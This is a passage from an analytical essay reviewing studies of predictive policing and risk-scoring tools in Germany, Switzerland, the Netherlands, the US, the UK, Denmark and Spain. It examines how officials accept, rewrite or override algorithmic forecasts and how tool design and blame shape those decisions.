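These operators shaped the software's output as well as filtering it. Moving the threshold with the workload has much the same effect as using a fixed-length list, because whether a burglary raises an alert then depends partly on how busy the week is. The missing alerts never appear on the screen, so nobody discusses them or goes through the checklist for them.

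Alerts that an operator's criteria filter out don't count towards the acceptance rate. Suppose an operator accepts ten of 20 alerts, then tightens the criteria so that eight of the ten rejected alerts no longer appear. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 83%, but patrols still go to the same places. The gap between the departments that reported 50% and those that reported 80% could therefore partly reflect their settings rather than how much their operators trust the software.

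### Whether the forecasts prevented burglaries

When police departments in Germany and Switzerland began to buy forecasting software, burglary had become a political issue and politicians wanted quick results. A senior officer recalled an order to start the following week. Burglary figures then fell, by 10% to 40% in the departments that gave numbers to Egbert and Leese, and some officers were content to call that a success.

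The fall in burglaries is weak evidence that the software works. Police in Germany recorded 167,136 residential burglaries in 2015 and 116,540 in 2017, but the figures also fell where police did not use forecasts. In Switzerland, the three cantons that used PRECOBS were far from the best performers, according to *Precobs* (2023) by AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that investigates automated systems.

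In the autumn of 2015, one police department moved its extra patrols to help with the arrival of refugees, while PRECOBS kept producing alerts. According to an officer there, follow-up burglaries then happened in all of the predicted areas. Egbert and Leese treat this as anecdotal at best. It is one person's recollection, and burglaries in the city were rising at the time.

Gerstner (2017) evaluated Baden-Württemberg's first trial, in the winter of 2015–16, and found some positive signs but nothing conclusive. Partly for that reason, the police stopped using the program when the licence ran out at the end of 2016. They tried it again from August 2017, and this time Gerstner and Dohse added a randomised experiment. After an operator accepted an alert, a web application randomly determined whether the operator would forward it to the local police. Operators forwarded 95 alerts and held back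 76.

The table shows how often another burglary followed in the alert area, with the number of alerts in brackets.

| | Forwarded | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | 18% (of 22) | 33% (of 18) |
| Operator forecasts | 27% (of 63) | 16% (of 56) |

Forwarding an automatic alert appears to have helped, while forwarding an operator forecast appears to have made things worse. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with so few alerts, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. There is no evidence in these figures that the operators' additional forecasts were better than the software's own alerts.

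After statistical adjustment, Gerstner and Dohse did find a significant effect of about 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries for each forwarded alert. Alerts that operators held back were followed by an average of 0.42 burglaries. The estimate is hard to interpret because they adjusted for police presence, among other factors, and forwarding an alert is meant to increase police presence. Patrol time also rose near burglaries without a forwarded alert, but by less.

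The Stuttgart police recorded about 79 hours of work per alert. If the effect is real, preventing one burglary took around 270 hours. Gerstner and Dohse question whether the many operator forecasts and the heavy use of patrols in Stuttgart were worthwhile.

The experiment also did not test whether operators rejected the right alerts, because the web application dealt only with alerts that an operator had already accepted. Testing this would require the police to forward a random selection of the rejected alerts as well.

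Other German states developed their own programs and judged them more broadly. North Rhine-Westphalia listed six criteria for its software SKALA, only one of which concerned burglary and clearance figures. Others included whether the software had produced a risk estimate for every neighbourhood and whether the police had built the estimates into their daily work. Lower Saxony could not prove that its program PreMAP had a direct effect on crime, but credited it with improving communication between police units. In Baden-Württemberg, too, the officers Gerstner and Dohse interviewed valued PRECOBS mainly because it quickly gave them a clear overview of recent burglaries. A department can have good reasons to keep such a program even if the forecasts prevent little crime.

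Several departments have nonetheless stopped using PRECOBS. The canton of Basel-Land dropped it in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's needs for crime analysis. AlgorithmWatch mentions no such decision in Zurich or Aargau. The Zurich city police's list of data systems (Stadtpolizei Zürich, *Verzeichnis der Informationsbestände Stadtpolizei*, 2024) doesn't include PRECOBS, but this is weak evidence that the force has dropped it, because the list does include a general system for situation reports that could include forecasts. Gerstner and Dohse report that Bavaria, Saxony and several Swiss cantons were using or testing a newer version, PRECOBS Enterprise. In *Swiss police automated crime predictions but has little to show for it*, Kayser-Bril (2020) reviewed three systems used by Swiss police and courts and could not establish their real-world effects because the authorities disclosed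 too little.

### How far the findings apply

PRECOBS uses fixed rules and few data points, so it is about as easy to question as a predictive tool can be. Even so, operators worried about rejecting its alerts and struggled to explain their doubts. Egbert and Leese expect the operator's role to become more important as forecasting systems get more complex and less transparent.

The alerts also concern places. A mistaken alert wastes some patrol time and may lead to needless checks of people who happen to be there, but it does not label anyone. Operators may behave differently with a named person's file, where wrongly accepting or rejecting an alert could do more harm.

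Police staff gave the acceptance rates of 50% and 80% in interviews, and nobody else can check them against the departments' records because the researchers anonymised the departments. Egbert and Leese also did their fieldwork when the software was new and the media were watching it closely. Operators may check alerts less carefully once the software is routine.

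## How forecasts reach patrol officers and what officers do with them

After a PRECOBS operator accepts an alert, other people decide what happens on the street. At a police station in a large Dutch city, the staff who passed forecasts on to police managers gradually replaced the forecasts with their own advice, and the managers did not notice. Waardenburg (2021) followed these staff from October 2016 to April 2019 for *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*. The study draws on 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews with the staff, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers.

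### From a map to a single slide

The Dutch police developed their own forecasting software, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimates the chance of burglary, car theft and similar crimes in each one. It bases these estimates on 47 variables, including recent crimes nearby and the average house price. A map shows the squares with the highest estimates for each four-hour block of the coming week.

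The lead developer doubted that patrol officers would want to interpret such a map, so the police gave the task to their information officers and renamed them intelligence officers. These were back-office staff who had until then searched databases on request. The data scientists assumed that they could explain the forecasts without knowing how the software produced them.

At first the intelligence officers simply copied the forecasts into a document. A week has 42 four-hour blocks and the software covered four types of crime, so copying them all took 168 menu selections. The list contained about 28 time slots and 56 locations, and managers found it too long and too vague to use.

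The intelligence officers then tried to find out why particular squares turned red. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but did not tell them which ones had mattered for a given forecast. CAS uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted variables, so someone could in principle have calculated each variable's contribution. But a large contribution from house prices, for example, would not have explained why burglars chose a particular street.

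The intelligence officers learned more from looking through old burglary reports. If residents had been out all day, the report gave a period such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of the period, which would explain why it forecast so many burglaries in the morning. They suggested another method, but the data scientists defended theirs as the only scientifically proven one. When an intelligence officer pointed out that CAS was forecasting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place really was a car park.

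The intelligence officers began to edit the forecasts. They cut the list to five time slots and two locations, and deleted burglary forecasts for places with no burglaries the week before. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes two intelligence officers who chose two new hotspots over two familiar ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored if the locations never changed.

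They also added information from police databases, including the names and pictures of possible suspects. The police had kept data on individuals out of CAS, partly to prevent profiling. Adding this information could turn a forecast about a place into a warning about a person before the briefing, without the software's involvement.

The intelligence officers eventually had their local IT desk build a tool in Excel. It helped them sort past police reports and calculated likely crime times from the whole period in each report, but it made no forecasts. One officer described first spotting a problem, then checking whether the CAS forecasts matched. Researchers call following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what one already believes "selective adherence". The same officer later said that the team no longer referred to CAS. At regional and national meetings, intelligence officers from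 other stations also spoke of the need to replace the forecasts, so the practice was probably not unique to this station.

### Why human advice passed for machine output

Managers asked for as little detail as possible, and eventually they got one slide with brief advice and no source. The head of the intelligence department told staff not to bother managers with which tools they had used. In meetings, managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually followed the advice.

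The intelligence officers also benefited from the arrangement. Their old job had low status, and one of them described it as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. Now they had a regular slot in management meetings. They had little reason to correct the managers' impression, though Waardenburg does not accuse them of protecting their position.

Burglaries in the police station's area fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for this, and internally its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. Even if patrols did prevent some burglaries, the algorithm would not deserve all the credit, because intelligence officers had selected and rewritten the forecasts that managers used to plan those patrols.

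Patrol officers came to trust the algorithm more as people took over more of its tasks. One told Waardenburg and colleagues that with so many variables, the machine "must really be a monster". Another wondered whether anyone could predict a burglar's behaviour, but left the question to those who understood the system. This officer also considered neighbourhood officers subjective and thought the data might contradict them. Neighbourhood officers had previously written the to-do lists for patrols, but management took over this task and relied mainly on the intelligence officers for the content.

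At a briefing in June 2018, a slide showed a man as a possible suspect for nuisance offences. Several officers objected that he was a much more serious criminal and it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. An intelligence officer had found the man in a database and added him by hand. The patrol officers deferred to this colleague's judgement over their own without anyone asking the colleague for a reason.

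The commander appealed to the department's authority and did not mention the algorithm, so this episode does not prove a belief that machines are objective. The interviews are more direct evidence of that belief, but the 2018 paper draws on only six interviews with patrol officers. If the officers did believe that CAS had produced the advice, their response resembles automation bias, except that they trusted a human suggestion too much because they thought it came from a machine.

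### Officers who doubted the forecasts and followed them anyway

Patrol officers in Philadelphia were much less impressed by forecasts. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, report on just over 100 eight-hour shifts that researchers spent in patrol cars during an experiment in 2015 and early 2016. A program called HunchLab marked three squares in each police district for every shift, each with sides of 500 feet (about 150 metres). The experimenters randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five:

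- In the control group, officers patrolled as usual.
- In the awareness group, officers heard about the squares at roll call and went there when they could.
- In the marked-car group, the district also assigned a police car to the squares.
- In the unmarked-car group, the district assigned an unmarked car instead.

The researchers, who rode only in the assigned cars, heard from many officers that the forecasts were wrong or that forecasting crime was impossible. Two officers complained that the same squares had come up three nights in a row without any violence, while a homicide had happened a block outside one of them. Others wanted the researchers to ask street officers where to put the squares. The officers had no such objection to the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps were more acceptable because they left the interpretation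 to the officers.

The sociologist Sarah Brayne heard a similar account during fieldwork in the Los Angeles police department, where a captain told her how patrol officers typically respond to a forecast. Ratcliffe and colleagues quote the captain's imitation of an officer who has worked there for ten years and already knows that there is always crime at that intersection.

The Philadelphia officers could not learn much about the quality of the forecasts from their own experience, because violent crime in such a small area during a single shift is so rare that even a good forecast will usually seem wrong. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers came across the predicted type of crime in progress inside a square.

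Much of the anger was also about radio calls and staffing, and had little to do with the algorithm. The assigned cars were exempt from radio calls outside their squares, and officers hated listening to calls their colleagues had to handle without them. They were allowed to back up a colleague who asked for help, but many did not understand this at first. The department had no extra cars for the experiment, and a supervisor said a senior officer had promised cars and overtime that never arrived.

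Some officers saw advantages. One who had worked in the district for years was surprised to discover streets they had never patrolled. Others had more time to talk to residents, who sometimes told them about recent crimes.

Despite their doubts, officers in the assigned cars patrolled the squares. One night they drove to a shop in a square marked for violent crime and found a woman begging outside. An officer recorded her identity card, planned to complete the pedestrian stop form later, and told her to move on. Later, in a quieter square whose selection made no sense to them, the same officers told half a dozen children playing in the street to go home because of the curfew. The software had selected the squares, but the officers decided to act on begging and a curfew violation, which it had not predicted.

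Ratcliffe reported separately that property crime fell in the squares with marked cars, though probably not by enough to affect the figures for a whole district. No other type of patrol produced a meaningful reduction. The marked cars could therefore have reduced property crime even with sceptical officers in them. The experiment did not show that HunchLab chose better locations than the officers would have, because no group of officers had a dedicated car and chose their own squares.

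### Plans to make British officers comply

Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019 for *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020). A chief inspector who was helping to develop forecasting software wanted it to direct officers through their phones, much as Uber's app directs drivers. An officer near a predicted hotspot would get a notification, accept the task, and then be told, for example, to patrol the area on foot for 20 minutes.

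Officers who had used forecasts were less enthusiastic. Several said they already knew what the software predicted, such as that shoplifting happens in shopping centres. A detective inspector said the same about a domestic violence tool, which identified people and places already familiar from recent cases. Others worried about bias in the records. One officer explained that the police disproportionately stop young black men, so forecasts based on stop-and-search data would send officers after young black men again.

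The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey conclude that officers will keep deciding how much forecasts influence their work, and that full automation is unlikely.

The interviews support the claim that officers distrust forecasts better than they support the prediction about what officers will do. Many interviewees worked in intelligence, data analysis or technology policy, and the published analysis does not use observations of patrols. An officer may tell a researcher that he or she ignores the software but still drive to the hotspot when a sergeant is checking. The Philadelphia officers went to the hotspots even though they were at least as scornful of the forecasts.

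The chief inspector expected resistance and wanted to turn compliance into a game. Officers would score points for reaching a hotspot and for completing a task there, such as visiting a shop that had often been robbed. The force could publish the scores, and superiors could recognise the top scorers. The chief inspector said this would draw officers away from the fast main roads they preferred and into side streets. Some officers already planned to get around the system by activating the software and then doing as they liked.

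### Denmark's disappointing "super weapon"

Danish police managers had similarly high hopes for POL-INTEL, a platform from Palantir, which also built ELITE. It lets officers search and analyse data from separate police databases together. The police called it a "super weapon" and originally wanted it to forecast crime. In *The Digital Leviathan*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and police documents, Karlsson (2024) finds that the police rarely achieved the promised effects in full.

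In March 2018, a police director announced that the Danish police had dropped the forecasting function. The director said Denmark had too little crime for a system to calculate where the next burglary would happen. The police had also planned to connect 12 databases but postponed four. They added two of the four in 2019, but the number-plate readers and the telephone data system were still not connected when Karlsson finished the thesis.

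Karlsson writes as a critic of the police, but an internal police report from November 2019 supports this part of the argument. In it, the police admitted that POL-INTEL had not delivered several of the expected benefits. They partly blamed the adjustment that the platform required of its users, and said they still had to build analysis into their daily work and decisions.

A senior analyst gave Karlsson a different reason why their unit had largely stopped using POL-INTEL and switched to open-source tools. Palantir's code is secret, and the unit could not change how the platform structured the data. This is one unit's experience, but it resembles the Dutch case, where staff also preferred simpler tools that they could inspect.

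Danish analysts still make predictions, but they do much of the work themselves. To find out who stole a digger from a building site, for example, an analyst has to search under perhaps three crime codes, because officers classify such thefts differently. The search can produce hundreds of incidents, which the analyst reads through for similarities. In police guidance, prediction is the last step of this kind of analysis, after the analyst has understood why something is happening.

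### Does ignoring forecasts keep policing in human hands?

If officers ignore most forecasts, are free to go elsewhere and nobody checks, the software probably has little influence on policing. It may have more when managers record whether officers visited the predicted areas. A patrol officer at the Dutch station said that managers used to hope officers would drive around those areas a bit, but now officers had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing.

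Suppose an officer thinks patrolling a predicted area is pointless but spends 20 minutes there to satisfy the sergeant. A researcher would class the officer as resisting based on an interview, but as complying based on a location log. The log better describes the effect on residents, because the software has brought a police car to their street and increased their chance of being stopped.

Even where compliance is low, the few forecasts that officers do use can matter. In many countries, officers need specific grounds to stop somebody. Sandhu and Fussey discuss the American legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, who asked in 2012 whether a combination of individually innocent facts could justify a stop. They warn that officers might use the supposed objectivity of a forecast to justify such a stop. Officers who ignored 95 forecasts out of 100 could still use the other five to justify stops that would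 otherwise have been unlawful. Neither Sandhu and Fussey's interviews nor the Philadelphia ride-alongs include such a stop, so this remains only a possibility. The officer would still choose whether to make the stop, so the forecast would widen the officer's power without automating the decision.

High compliance is also a poor measure of automation. If a forecast only matches what officers already know, they comply by going where they would have gone anyway. The Dutch managers followed nearly all the advice they received, but by the end that advice came from the intelligence officers.

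A more useful question is whether the patrol would have gone somewhere else if the software had marked a different place. The assigned cars in Philadelphia clearly would have. At the Dutch station, some patrols would have in the middle of the study, when intelligence officers were still choosing from the CAS forecasts, but most would not have after the officers switched to their own tool. The British interviews cannot show whether patrols would have gone elsewhere, because that requires tracing particular forecasts to particular patrols.

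### Mistaking people for software, and software for people

The Dutch managers mistook human judgement for machine output. An auditor who examined only CAS could make the same mistake. CAS contains no data on individuals, so the auditor might conclude that the forecasts did not direct officers towards particular people, although the briefing slides did. Complaints about the algorithm would also be misdirected, since correcting it would not have changed what patrol officers saw.

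Police forces and vendors can promote predictive software by crediting it with arrests. *From pre-emption to slowness*, an article on predictive policing, recounts a story that news outlets often repeated about PredPol, an American forecasting program. The software sent officers in Santa Cruz, California, to a car park, where they found two women peering into cars and arrested them over outstanding warrants and drug possession. PredPol selected the location, but the arrests depended on what the officers noticed there and on existing warrants. The Danish police similarly publicised two arrests in 2018 that they attributed to POL-INTEL, one in a rape case and one of a pickpocket. A former police director told Karlsson that publicising the arrests was a way to show taxpayers what they had got for their money.

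The opposite error is to mistake machine output for human judgement. If the form for the Philadelphia stop records only that a woman was begging, a reader will assume that officers happened to notice her, when in fact software had sent them to that block. A study of such forms would underestimate the software's influence. If the Dutch intelligence officers had not checked the old burglary reports, managers might have scheduled extra morning patrols because of how CAS recorded the time of a burglary, and the schedule would have looked like the managers' own plan.

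Avoiding both errors requires a record of the original forecast, each change made to it, and the patrol that followed. The managers could not do this because the Dutch slides included the advice but not its source.

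## Risk scores for individuals and the cost of disagreeing with them

PRECOBS operators had to justify rejecting an alert about a street, and several hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful one. Officials who use scores for named people face similar pressure, and the people scored have more to lose. Spanish police use such a tool to protect women from violent partners, and US immigration officers have used one to decide whom to detain. The UK Home Office uses one to flag immigration cases for action, and an English police force uses one to rank offenders. The four tools differ in whether an official may change the result, in which direction, and how much effort or risk a change involves for the official.

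### What goes in and what the result triggers

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form for a system called VioGén. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version police had used since 2019. The officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent. Indicators in the previous version included death threats, signs of extreme jealousy and the woman's own belief that the man might kill her. The software adds up the indicators, weighting some more heavily, and assigns one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Spain revised the system in 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

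Each level comes with a set of protection measures. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Police must reassess the risk within 72 hours if it is extreme and within 60 days if it is low.

When the designers of the previous version set the boundaries between risk levels, they wanted to miss few women who would be attacked again, to place most serious cases at medium or above, and to keep the number of cases at each level in proportion to the resources for protecting them. A woman's risk level therefore depended partly on police resources.

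US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the scoring rules from documents that they obtained through a lawsuit. An officer interviewed the person, and the software combined the answers with criminal and immigration records. It rated the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. From these two ratings it produced one of four results:

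- release the person;
- detain the person but allow release on bond, a payment that the person gets back by complying;
- detain the person without bond;
- leave the decision to a supervisor.

By early 2013, the tool guided decisions on at least 350,000 people a year. Evans runs an immigrants' rights clinic, and both authors regard the tool as a cover for mass detention. But their account of how it worked is based on the agency's own documents.

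The UK Home Office's tool is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the country. The data include people's health and vulnerabilities, and information from the GPS tags some of them have to wear.

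The Home Office described IPIC more modestly to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in the UK, as part of a programme of "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and recommends an immigration action that an official could consider next. The aim is to save staff from searching for the next suitable case. On this description, IPIC sorts cases without estimating anybody's risk, so it may not be a predictive tool in the strict sense, though it still singles out individuals for attention. The Home Office refused to list the actions it recommends, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system.

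The English police force in *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) multiplies two numbers for every suspect and convicted offender in its database. One is the estimated risk of reoffending, which the software calculates from the number and timing of the person's offences over the past two years. The other is a harm score, which adds up points for each offence in the person's career, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, so three burglaries score higher than one murder. The result has no fixed consequence. Detectives use it to decide which suspects to pursue first, so a high score can make someone wanted for shoplifting a priority. Other officers use it to decide whom to support or restrict.

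| Tool | What goes in | What the result triggers | Who may change it | What disagreeing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | A police questionnaire | Protection measures and a date for the next assessment | The officer, but only upwards | More protection work |
| Risk Classification Assessment | An interview and official records | A recommendation to detain or release | A supervisor, in either direction | A typed explanation |
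| IPIC | Immigration records | A recommended next action | The official handling the case | An explanation |
| English police scores | Past offences | A place on a ranked list | Any officer who uses the list | A justification to colleagues, and possible blame |

### Overrides in one direction

A VioGén officer may raise the risk level the software assigns but may not lower it. If the software rates a case as high risk and the officer thinks that is too high, the woman still gets the measures for high risk. This minimum is an automated decision by the definition used here, because no human judgement can reduce the protection below it. But the officer's answers to the questionnaire helped produce it.

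Officers reportedly keep the software's level in 95% of cases and use their power to change it in the other 5%. These figures are often repeated, but the evidence for them is weaker than that suggests. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both take them from a 2014 study, which predates the 2019 questionnaire. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, attributes the same numbers to Spanish officials, who may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old result.

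Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. That is different from officers leaving the score unchanged in 95% of cases, because every officer might still change it occasionally.

The 95% acceptance rate covers disagreement in only one direction, because officers cannot lower the level. If they thought it was too high in another 5% of cases, or in 30%, the rate would be the same. The rate also misses any disagreement that officers express through their answers. Marciniak cites two earlier studies in which staff who supervised offenders used their discretion over the inputs to get scores that matched their own judgement. Spanish officers could do the same by marking a doubtful indicator as absent. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do, but if it is common, the ban on lowering the level restricts them less than it appears to.

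At least 247 women were killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment, according to government figures cited by The Star. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. An officer had the power to raise the level in each of those cases.

Those 55 cases are 56% of the killings reviewed, but the two lowest levels also held between 87% and 94% of all active cases between 2015 and 2021. The remaining 6% to 13% of cases accounted for 44% of the killings, so women at the higher levels were several times as likely to be killed. Most of the killings could still happen at the lower levels because far more women were there. This comparison is rough, because the killings and the active cases cover different periods, and protection may have prevented some killings at the higher levels. It suggests that the software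 gives police some useful information about danger.

The totals do not show what the officers knew at the time, so we cannot tell from them whether the officers should have raised the level in those 55 cases. Raising a level means more protection work for a force with limited staff. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the software more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

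### Explanations and blame

ICE officers had to explain why they disagreed with a recommendation, but not why they agreed. The training materials for IPIC describe the same imbalance, and also give officials longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials to accept recommendations, especially when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

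Both features could have innocent explanations. A manager who wants to improve the rules needs to know why staff reject their results, and a rejected case can wait while an accepted one moves on to the next step. But whatever the form's purpose, staff who disagree still have to spend time filling it in. Privacy International gives no acceptance rate for IPIC, so its evidence concerns the tool's design, not how officials use it.

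ICE's records allow a better test of whether having to write an explanation is what deters people from disputing a rating. Officers had to write one whether they disputed a low-risk or a high-risk rating. If writing the explanation were the main obstacle, they should have disputed both ratings about equally often, provided both were equally accurate.

Officers disputed low ratings much more often than high ones. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Under the software version in use around the 2012 election, officers disagreed in 33% of cases with a low rating for danger to the public and in 18% of those with a high rating. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, they disagreed in 20% of cases with a low rating and in less than 2% of those with a high one.

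*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports the same pattern in the final recommendations. Before June 2017, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but virtually none of the recommendations to detain. Judges who set bail in criminal cases override such tools' recommendations in both directions. In one study Hausman cites, they overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.

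A small calculation shows how blame could produce such a pattern. Suppose an official believes that a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Following a wrong recommendation costs the official *A* in blame, rejecting a correct one costs *R*, and writing the explanation costs *E*. An official who cares only about these costs will reject the recommendation if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R* + *E*,

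which is the same as *p* > (*R* + *E*) / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose an official receives 4 units of blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime and 1 unit for detaining a harmless person, and that having to explain an override is as unwelcome as 0.5 units of blame. These numbers are invented, but a wrongful release plausibly attracts more blame, because a harmless person in detention has no chance to prove the official wrong. For a recommendation to release, *A* is 4 and *R* is 1, so the official overrides it once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 30%. For a recommendation to detain, the values swap, and the official overrides it only once that chance exceeds 90%. Without the explanation, the thresholds would be 20% and 80%. The explanation therefore raises each threshold by ten percentage points, while the difference in blame accounts for the 60-point gap between them.

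If having to explain a rejection is as bad for the official as being blamed for following a wrong recommendation, the official never rejects a recommendation, even when certain that it is wrong. Recommendations are then binding in practice, although every official has the formal power to override them. Real officials also care about the people they deal with, which has the same effect as a larger *A* and makes them more willing to reject a recommendation they believe is wrong.

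The pattern at ICE may have causes other than blame. Hausman suggests that officers lack the independence of judges because they answer to supervisors. Koulish and Calvo attribute much of the pattern to officers' preference for tough decisions, and they have some evidence that politics mattered. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over 44 days around that time, officers disputed 26% of low ratings for danger to the public, but they disputed 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% on the day after that. Two days of data are weak evidence, but the software had not changed, so the jump must have come from the officers or from the cases they happened to handle.

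Outside pressure can also come from a target. Until 2017, the US Congress required the immigration authorities to maintain a minimum number of detention beds, most recently 34,000. The law did not require them to fill the beds, but Evans and Koulish note that it may have encouraged them to.

### Scores that oblige officers to look

No rule in the English police force stops officers from passing over a person with a high score. But a chief inspector told Marciniak of a fear that something terrible would happen and somebody would then ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Before the force had scores, officers could miss a dangerous person among thousands of files without anyone noticing, whereas now there is a record of the high score.

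Officers could not keep an eye on everyone they arrested and feared overlooking someone, so they welcomed the scores as protection. The force used the scores as a reference point in meetings where it divided up its work, and anyone who wanted to ignore one had to justify it. The chief inspector was content to leave a high-scoring person alone if the score reflected old offences, because "at least we looked at it and made that decision." Officers therefore had to look at a high-scoring case, but they could still decide to do nothing.

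Officers could check each score properly because the platform let them open the files behind it. One woman appeared on the force's list of most wanted people after police arrested her and more than 20 others in a murder inquiry. They had not charged her, so officers took her off the list. The developers had meant to count only offences that led to a conviction or were still before the courts, so her score should not have risen. Another officer pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness in the records.

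In another case, the software identified a risk that the officers had missed. A neighbour reported that one brother had threatened the other, and the officers who attended saw no great danger. The software then gave the incident a very high score. Somebody checked the history of the brother who made the threat and concluded that he might well use a knife. The police then put much stricter safeguards in place.

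Officers also kept track of people whom the software could not identify. A detective described a woman who received threatening items through the post and was later stabbed. The software had no earlier offending from which to calculate a high score. A neighbourhood sergeant said that residents' complaints about drug use and disorder mattered as much as the high scores, although the people responsible often scored too low to appear near the top of the list.

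Staffing limited what anyone could do with the list. The chief inspector expected new names at the top every week or two, while working with one person took three to six months. There was no policy on whether to drop a current case for a new one, so the chief inspector relied on gut instinct and tried to manage "the top one or two". An officer who does not act on the third person on such a list has not disagreed with the score, but may still get the blame if that person attacks someone.

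These interviews probably show the tool at its best. In 2018 Marciniak spoke to seven keen users, all suggested by the manager in charge of introducing the platform. Even they understood only in general terms how the software calculated the scores, although the platform included an explanation. Officers who use it less may check fewer files or ignore the scores.

### Changing the software instead of the decision

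The override rate at ICE fell sharply after the first year. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a 2015 government review that put the rate at nearly 22% for the first year and 7.6% after changes to the software in 2014.

Supervisors agreed with the tool's recommendations largely because the agency had changed the tool to match their decisions, not because they had learned to trust it. The table compares recommendations with decisions in early 2013, using figures from Evans and Koulish.

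| | Recommended | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | – |

Supervisors were stricter about bond than the software, often because of drink-driving. Some local offices detained everyone with such an offence on their record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In about 30% of cases involving drink- or drug-driving, supervisors overrode a recommendation to allow bond and ordered detention without bond. The agency planned to change the tool's scores where necessary to match ICE policy, rather than ask these offices to follow the tool.

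In January 2014, the agency relabelled some people with criminal records from low to moderate risk. Evans and Koulish found that it based this change on supervisors' past decisions to detain such people, not on evidence that people with such records had committed new crimes after release. Many of these cases now got the result "supervisor to determine". A supervisor who detained the person was no longer overriding a recommendation and did not have to explain the decision, so some disagreements disappeared from the statistics even though people were treated the same as before.

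Officers also adapted. In the year after the 2012 election, their rate of disagreement fell from 30% to a little over 15% while the software stayed the same. Overrides therefore fell because both the officers and the software changed, and we cannot tell from a low override rate alone which one adapted to the other.

The agency's leadership later narrowed what the tool could recommend. In 2015, the tool stopped recommending bond, as The Intercept (2020) reported from records that a civil liberties group had obtained. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE data, dates this change to February of that year. On 5 June 2017, the agency also removed the recommendation to release, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The agency cut referrals by two-thirds at the same time, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases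 out of ten.

When journalists asked about the change, the Department of Homeland Security said it would bring the agency's processes into line with an executive order by President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of releasing migrants while their cases are pending. The department did not suggest in this explanation that migrants had become more dangerous or more likely to abscond.

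Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the change. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detaining many people it would previously have recommended releasing. When officers decided to release someone, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

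This is strong evidence that the recommendation itself mattered. Trump had signed the order in January, so officers' response to his policy alone would not explain why releases dropped suddenly in June. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of simultaneous changes to the risk scores, but both were changes to the software.

Officials could still release people after June 2017, and did so in about one case in 20, so a human judgement could have changed each outcome. But in roughly another one in 20, the outcome depended on which options the agency had left in the software. The agency had changed its policy through a software setting, and Hausman argues that it should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

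According to Koulish and Calvo, the Obama administration introduced the tool as a "nudge" towards less punitive decisions, with officers free to disagree if they typed a reason. Because only disagreement needed a reason, whoever set the recommendation decided which choice officers had to defend. The requirement was meant to make unnecessary detention a little harder, but after June 2017 it made release harder.

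### The case for limiting discretion

Letting officials freely override any score would be a good idea only if their judgement were better than the score, or at least added something to it.

*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) examines how well police in England and Wales predict which cases will lead to serious further offences. Police have to make these predictions with little help apart from a questionnaire that the researchers call flawed. As with burglary forecasts, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm if the police act on it and prevent the offence.

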